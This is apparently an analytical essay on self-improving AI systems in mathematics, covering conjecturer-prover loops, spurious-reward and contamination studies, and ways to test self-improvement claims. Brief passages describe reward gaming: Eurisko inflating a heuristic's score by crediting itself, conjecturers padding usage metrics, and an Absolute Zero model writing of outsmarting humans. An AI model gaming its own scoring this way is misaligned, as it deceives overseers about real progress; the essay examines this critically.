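The conjecturer earns the most when the prover answers correctly half the time. If the pass rate is p, the answers have variance v = p(1 − p), and the reward for a valid question is

exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02).

This gives 1 at p = 1/2 and about 0.37 at p = 1/8. Because the answer comes from a document, a common mistake can't become the official answer by majority vote. But the system accepts any question with the right format, even if the answer doesn't follow from it. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward if half of the prover's answers happen to match the passage.

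Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model | 43.0 |
| SPICE | 44.9 |

In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. It averaged 53.4 on the mathematics benchmarks with mathematical documents alone and 50.6 with a mixture of mathematical and general documents, but the mixture was better overall.

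The results need an independent check. For another model, OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's 11 scores match the best competing score to one decimal place. That would be a strange coincidence, so the table may contain a mistake.

### AM and Eurisko

People also decide which mathematics is worth doing, and programs have attempted this since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician, 1976) searched for interesting concepts and conjectures but didn't prove theorems. It represented each concept as a short Lisp program. For example, a program that checked whether two lists had the same length represented equality between numbers. AM created new concepts by modifying these programs.

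AM used hundreds of hand-written rules, called heuristics, to choose which concepts to modify and which experiments to run, and to rate how interesting the results were. It kept a list of possible tasks, and repeatedly carried out the most promising one and updated the list. It started with simple ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes.

AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM could discover new fields but not the powerful new heuristics needed to explore them, since heuristics that work well for sets don't necessarily help with prime numbers.

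They also explained why AM had done so well at first. Lisp and mathematics are closely related, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful mathematical concept, but the same kinds of change usually ruined a heuristic. The choice of Lisp had therefore given AM a hidden advantage beyond the knowledge in its rules.

Lenat's *EURISKO* described a successor that could create and change its own heuristics and worked in several fields besides mathematics. The program also became an early example of a system exploiting its own scoring, when one of its heuristics gained a very high value by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable concepts.

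Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's early success did not lead to a generation of automated mathematicians. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, credited AM with interesting and novel behavior but called it a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Researchers now often do better by removing one part of a system at a time to see its effect. But SGS has a limitation much like AM's, since its guide doesn't learn.

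### Measuring mathematical interest

Training a model to produce interesting conjectures requires a way to score how interesting they are. An obvious measure is how often later proofs use a theorem. Some of the theorems in Ota and colleagues' library are interesting by this measure, since they helped GPT-5 solve textbook problems.

A related measure is compression, or how much a theorem shortens the rest of mathematics. Suppose a lemma and its proof take up 30 lines, and citing it replaces 12 lines with one. Each use saves 11 lines, so the lemma reduces the total length from the third use on. Minimo's long statement about multiplying e by itself would only add length, because no other proof needs it.

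A conjecturer could exploit either measure by writing hundreds of pointless theorems that all use the same lemma. Counting only uses in proofs of theorems that people chose would be safer. Even then, the score wouldn't be available until later, because a new theorem hasn't been used yet. Some famous results would also score poorly. Few proofs rely on Fermat's Last Theorem itself, although the methods developed to prove it have been extremely useful.

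Hand-made rules can score a conjecture immediately. *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) uses such rules to select conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. Most are inequalities between measurements of a graph. The program keeps the strongest version of each bound and prefers bounds that are exact for many known graphs. It also checks whether a conjecture follows from 559 known relations.

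To see how this check works, take a graph with n points. Let α be the size of the largest set of points with no edges between them, δ the smallest number of edges at any point, and ν the largest number of edges that share no endpoints. It is known that α ≤ n − δ and α ≤ n − ν. Averaging the two gives

α ≤ n − (δ + ν)/2.

A program could present this combination of two known bounds as a discovery, but it is weaker than the better of the two. The filter checks for such combinations automatically.

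The program searched for counterexamples in a collection of 348,207 graphs and with several search algorithms, which left 6,522 conjectures. Pastorek proved some nontrivial ones by hand but reports that the filters still let trivial statements through. The system can also send conjectures to Lean provers, though this stage has not yet been properly evaluated on the remaining conjectures. Someone would still have to find the ones worth reading even if the provers settled all 6,522.

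Language models can judge more flexibly whether a conjecture is interesting. In *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some AI agents develop a conjecture and arguments that would settle part of it, while others criticize its validity and research value. The critics reject restatements, direct consequences of known results and minor changes to a parameter. A successful conjecture must leave one to three clearly stated gaps in its proof or disproof.

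In the paper's example, two versions of an optimization method take a step from the same point. One argument bounds the distance between the points they reach, but it works only if both stay inside a certain region, and it doesn't prove that they do. Even a partial argument like this can show a mathematician where to start.

Long and colleagues tested whether MECA could reconstruct the main conclusions of existing papers from background material alone. This compares MECA's choices with those of mathematicians, but the researchers selected the material with the conclusions in mind, so people had already made part of the choice. They also produced 100 new problems, which they report are worth researching and remain difficult for automated provers. Difficulty alone is weak evidence that a problem is interesting, as the chains of "or" clauses in SGS showed. The researchers' blind assessment of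 the problems' quality is more relevant.

### Whether taste can be learned

People learn mathematical taste, so AI may be able to learn it too. Students see which questions their teachers admire, and the literature records which theorems and definitions other mathematicians went on to use. A model could learn to predict such choices. Bailey and colleagues rely on a limited form of this idea when they use a guide to score practice problems.

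A system might also learn from results rather than imitation alone, as AlphaZero did when it learned to evaluate chess positions. But the feedback would be much slower, because a chess game ends within a few hundred moves, while it may take decades to find out whether a definition is useful. A model trained on past choices might also learn which topics were fashionable. Hubert and colleagues call a sense of taste, interest or beauty an open research question. They add that research mathematics requires building theories with new concepts, while AlphaProof's contest problems use concepts already in its library.

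In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) objects to judging mathematics by its theorems. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, endorses William Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding. He contrasts "official math", the formal system of axioms and theorems, with "secret math", the intuition that lets people work with that system. He complains that the profession rewards whoever proves the hardest theorem, while "definitions are worth zero points".

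Bessis's example is a theorem from one of his own unpublished papers, which he ranks as his second-best result. It was easy to prove and fairly easy to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it natural. Other mathematicians later used those definitions in a 700-page book, and Bessis used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

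This is a good argument against rewarding conjecturers only for difficulty. Once the definitions were in place, a strong prover might have proved Bessis's theorem on every attempt, and Absolute Zero's rule would then have given no reward for proposing it. Systems such as STP and SGS also earn nothing for inventing a definition, because they write new statements with the definitions they already have. AM was more ambitious in this respect, since it tried to invent new concepts.

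Bessis's example leaves open whether a machine could find good definitions. A compression score could credit a definition for every proof it shortens, so Bessis's definitions might have scored well once people began to use them. But if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, such a score is only a proxy for whether people understand more than they did before. A machine could learn to choose excellent questions and still need people to find out whether its answers improved their understanding.

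### A warning in Absolute Zero's output

People also notice things that a reward doesn't measure. While training Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues occasionally found reasoning that worried them, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In their example, from step 132, the model sets out to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output is very hard to predict. The stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

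The model's job was to write difficult puzzles, which could explain why the text sounds sinister. In their prompts for two of the puzzle types, the researchers ask for programs that require deep reasoning and describe the task as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". The reward also favors hard puzzles. The paper doesn't identify the prompt that produced the example, but a model with these instructions could easily describe its task as outsmarting someone.

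The example is therefore weak evidence that self-play gave the model a hostile goal. The researchers mention several cases but don't report how often they occurred or whether the model wrote similar things before training. Such statements would be more worrying if they became common during training, appeared in unrelated tasks or accompanied harmful actions.

A self-improvement loop can produce text that nobody expected and that its reward doesn't address. For example, the Python checks used by Zhao and colleagues don't cover the model's stated reasons for writing a puzzle. They conclude that such systems still need oversight, and acknowledge that their paper doesn't address how to manage them safely. A useful next step would be to compare how often similar text appears when the same prompts are given to the model before training, the model after training, and a copy trained on ordinary problems.

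## Judging a claim of self-improvement

Comparing a trained model with a copy trained another way is also the best check on claims about mathematical ability. A score can rise over ten rounds of practice for reasons other than the loop. The system may have had more attempts than its baseline, or it may have recalled answers from its original training data.

### Five tests

A convincing claim of self-improvement passes these tests:

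1. A baseline with equal compute. The starting model gets as much computing as the loop used, including what went into training and writing problems.
2. Held-out problems. The test problems are new to the loop and also to the model it started from.
3. Results at one attempt and at many. Single-attempt scores alone can hide the pass@k crossover, where training lowers the number of problems a model can solve at all.
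4. Enough rounds to show a plateau. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for three or four rounds, depending on the experiment, and then got worse.
5. An account of help from stronger models. If a stronger model wrote solutions for the loop, the gain may be ordinary teaching.

What counts as equal compute depends on the purpose of the loop. Suppose 100,000 GPU-hours of training reduce the average search for a proof from 12 GPU-hours to 2. The training saves as much compute as it used after 10,000 theorems. Someone with only 300 theorems to prove would use far less compute by skipping the training and running the original search for 3,600 GPU-hours.

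Problems that a language model has never seen are hard to find. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that none had ever appeared on the internet. This rules out memorized solutions, but a developer can use such a test only once. The test also needs expert graders, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges.

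Small tests are also noisy. If a model's true score is s, its score on n randomly chosen problems has a standard error of about

√(s(1 − s)/n).

For a model that scores 40%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points on a 30-problem contest such as the AIME and about 2 points on a set of 500 problems. Testing both versions of a model on the same problems removes some of the noise, but a gain of four points on one year's AIME is still weak evidence of improvement.

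Help from stronger models matters more in some loops than in others. In Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), GPT-5 mini only filtered the target theorems and GPT-4.1 mini taught the guide its output format, so neither wrote proofs for the prover to copy. A teacher that supplies worked solutions helps much more. In that case, the natural control is to train the starting model directly on the teacher's output, without a loop.

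### What a cumulative solve rate measures

Many papers on theorem proving report a cumulative solve rate, which rises even if the prover learns nothing. Suppose a prover has a fixed pass rate of 0.001 on each of 1,000 theorems and makes eight attempts at each theorem per round:

| Rounds | Theorems solved so far | Theorems solved in the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 | 330 | 8 |
| 100 | 551 | 8 |
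| 200 | 798 | 8 |

A theorem also still counts as solved after the prover has forgotten how to prove it.

Reporting each round's results separately fixes both problems but leaves a third. When the prover finds a proof by luck, it trains on that proof and may then reproduce it every time. Its success rate on the training theorems rises, though it may be no better at proving others. The cumulative rate is a good measure of how many proofs a project has produced, but measuring the prover's general improvement requires held-out problems.

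### Random rewards that raised scores

The best-known warning about such claims comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO, and changed only the rule for giving rewards. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500. These are its gains after 300 training steps:

| Reward | An attempt earns 1 if | Gain in points |
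|---|---|---|
| True answers | Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the most common of 64 that the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | Its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

To test incorrect rewards, the researchers trained the model only on questions where the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded only wrong answers. The model still improved more than four-fifths as much as it did when rewarded for correct answers.

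The rows other than majority vote show that most of the gain didn't depend on the votes being right. If the researchers had tested only the majority vote, they could have reported that the model had taught itself mathematics almost as well as if it had been trained with an answer key.

Incorrect and random rewards nearly always failed to help models from other families, Llama and OLMo, and some got worse. The gains from these rewards were also smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. The 2025 AIME appeared after the models' training data ended, and there every reward except the one based on true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

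Part of the explanation is a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions included Python code, although it had no way to run code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the output 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the distance is 3√13. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with only 28.0% for those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0%, but 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

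The researchers then made the model begin every solution with a sentence proposing to use Python. This raised its score by 15 points without training, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. But using Python does not fully explain the model's gains. When the researchers rewarded incorrect answers only in solutions without Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

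### Memorized test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation, that Qwen's original training data might have included the test problems. This is called benchmark contamination. To check, they gave the models the beginning of each problem and asked for the rest. They cut one problem off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the original, and gave the right answer, 7.

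These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| Model and test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench is a newer test, and the version used came out in 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models. A model that was just good at guessing how problems end would have completed some of the LiveMathBench problems too.

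They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions of fractions and squares. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these with correct rewards, and its average reward ended up higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This is good evidence that correct rewards taught the model something, but weaker evidence about contamination, because long calculations differ from contest problems in many other ways, including how much a change of style can help.

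In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. In Llama, both predictions got worse. The researchers also copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and found that copying them at layers 18 to 20 restored many of the correct answers. They could raise or lower the model's reliance on memorized answers by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

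Yan and colleagues treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked, which favors their conclusion. Some of these questions came from the Minerva benchmark, where Wu and colleagues had found that the model could complete only 0.37% of the problems word for word. Some of the supposedly recalled answers may therefore have come from better formatting or a better choice of method.

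### The starting score and the update rule

Some of the reported gain may never have existed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and the team's follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a meaningless prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. That takes it to about 69%. Measured from there, random rewards added about 2 points and true answers about 10. (The comparison is a little harsh, since a better prompt might also have helped the trained models.)

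Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for their starting models well below the official or standardized ones. In several cases the trained model did worse than the properly measured starting model. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which gives the starting model an advantage, but adding such examples takes almost no effort or compute.

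It is also unclear why random rewards have any effect. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group, so random rewards should raise and lower the probability of an attempt equally often, whether or not it is correct. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change a probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with probability 0.4 can rise only to 0.48, but a word with probability 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. This slightly biases the model toward what it already tends to write.

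Two replies tested this explanation and came to different conclusions:

- Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat under two update rules that follow the true gradient. Under GRPO, performance went up in one run and down in another that differed only in its random seed.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words in their Qwen runs. Scores often improved when they turned it off.

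A single GRPO run can apparently raise a model's score a lot for reasons unrelated to the reward, so a developer who claims a gain should repeat the run with several seeds.

Chen and colleagues also dispute that contamination explains the gains. Random rewards helped two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on another model's solutions. The Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though its training broke down soon afterward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not benefit in the same way. But neither stronger model is clear evidence against contamination, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the original Llama and the model that taught it both show contamination on MATH-500.

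They offer a calculation to explain why strong models benefit. If n of G attempts are correct, replacing true rewards with coin flips costs the correct attempts an average total of

n(G − n)/G

in adjusted reward. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. So random rewards do less damage when a model is nearly always right. But this is only because true rewards would have taught it little in that case, and a smaller loss does not explain a gain.

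Shao and colleagues became more cautious in their revised abstract of February 2026, where they warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

### What this means for zero-data results

R-Zero and Absolute Zero reported their main results on Qwen models, and much of their evidence comes from standard mathematics benchmarks. Wu et al. and Yan et al. found signs of contamination in Qwen3 models as well as Qwen2.5. Even if a zero-data loop generates entirely new problems, its starting model may already have been trained on the test problems.

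Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics score by 10.9 points. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, even rewarding incorrect answers clearly improved the same model. About 94% of the model's average gain in those experiments came from problems on which it switched from writing code to reasoning in words, which worked better for it. A self-improvement loop that happened to make the model write less code could therefore raise its score even if the model learned no mathematics from the practice problems.

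R-Zero gained most of its points in the first round. The accuracy of its answer key, which was highest in that round, could explain this. So could a quick change in format or style, since spurious rewards produced most of their gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 50 steps.

Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. R-Zero's prover scored about five points higher with a trained conjecturer than with an untrained one. Both versions started from the same model and were evaluated on the same tests, so contamination can't easily explain the difference, although one version may have brought out more of the ability the model already had.

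A developer could test whether a gain depends on accurate rewards by running the loop again with random ones. If the score rises just as much, the accuracy of the rewards didn't matter. It would also help to run the loop on a second family of models and test on problems published after both families were trained. Memorized answers are less of a problem for loops that use Lean, because the model has to produce a proof and not just a final answer. However, the model may have seen a written proof of the same theorem in training.

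### OpenAI's 372 results

Contamination of this kind can't explain solutions to problems that nobody had solved. The 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 cover 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, compiled these figures four days later:

| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Major open problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 |
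| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | Another 27% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |

(The earlier figure of about 45% with Lean code, from Xena's blog post, includes papers with partial code.)

OpenAI withdrew the three papers within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found so far, and experts need months to read the papers that have no Lean proof.

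Among the strongest results was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width inside the region where they could lie. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to misstate the theorem. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis went further.

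The release included the number of problems attempted, 4,000, which developers often leave out. Without that number, a reader could not tell whether a model solves most of the problems it tries or has tried a great many. OpenAI's model had some success on about 9% of the 4,000, a remarkable rate for major open problems, though lower than the 45% the company announced earlier.

### Strength and its causes

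The October results leave no serious doubt that the model is very good at mathematics. They are much less informative about how it became so good. OpenAI's disclosures mostly concern how it used the model:

- It produced most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports. By contrast, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).
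- Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The zeta function result was an exception to the standard procedure.
- OpenAI published the prompts for ten of the proofs, along with a summary of the model's attempts at each of those problems.

None of this shows whether the model practiced on problems it had written itself. OpenAI was more specific about the much weaker prover that Polu, Han and colleagues built. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) explains that OpenAI trained the prover on each new proof the prover found.

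Other developers also vary in how much they disclose:

| System | Evidence that it is strong | Published evidence about its training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Three problems at the 2024 IMO | A detailed account, including the use of generated variants |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Five of six problems at the 2025 IMO | A detailed account of a loop that uses existing contest problems |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 Putnam problems | Reinforcement learning with feedback from Lean |
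| Axiom Prover | First place on Lean's formalization leaderboard, with 264 problems solved | The leaderboard records proofs, not training methods |

Axiom Math, the company behind Axiom Prover, may well train on generated problems, but a leaderboard ranking can't show whether it does. The prover's results could also come from a larger model, more human-written proofs or longer searches.

To find out how much self-generated practice contributes, a laboratory would have to train two copies of one model, one on generated problems and the other on existing ones, using the same amount of computing for each. It would then test both on the same new problems. Dong and Ma made a comparison of this kind in Isabelle, although they measured success on the training statements. For the largest models, only the laboratories can afford the experiment, and competition gives them a reason not to publish the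 result.

### Self-training and recursive self-improvement

A system that trains on its own proofs improves itself in one sense, but people often mean something stronger by self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, each gain also makes the system better at producing further gains. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress that repeated optimization alone does not establish that a system is improving itself recursively.

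Most of the loops in mathematics have a fixed learning procedure. In SGS, for example, the prover gets better at proving theorems, but people chose the reward, the update rule and the guide's instructions, and none of these change during training. The conjecturer is a borderline case because it learns to write the next round's practice problems. Its training mainly keeps the problems hard enough as the prover improves. This may prevent learning from slowing down without speeding it up.

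Scores alone rarely settle the question. Suppose two systems start at 40% on a test. The first removes 20% of its remaining errors in every round. The second gets better at learning, and removes 20%, then 25%, then 31%:

| Round | Fixed learning procedure | Improving learning procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 3 | 69% | 75% |

After three rounds, the two systems' scores are only six points apart. That gap could come from a lucky run, or from a test with many problems of similar difficulty that the second system happened to master at about the same time.

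A more direct test would train one fresh copy of the original prover with the conjecturer from a late round and another with the original conjecturer, using the same amount of compute for each. If the first copy learned faster, the loop would have improved the conjecturer's ability to train provers as well as the prover itself. Both conjecturers would need to keep adapting during the test, since problems suited to the late-round prover would be too hard for a fresh copy.

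Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. The studies they surveyed do not show that systems can improve themselves without restriction or at a reliably increasing rate.

Mathematical results could also feed back into AI development through better algorithms, and the October release includes improvements to some important ones. If one of them made the next model cheaper to train, a gain in mathematics would have increased the capacity for further gains. To show this, a laboratory would have to train the same model with the old and new algorithms and compare the cost.
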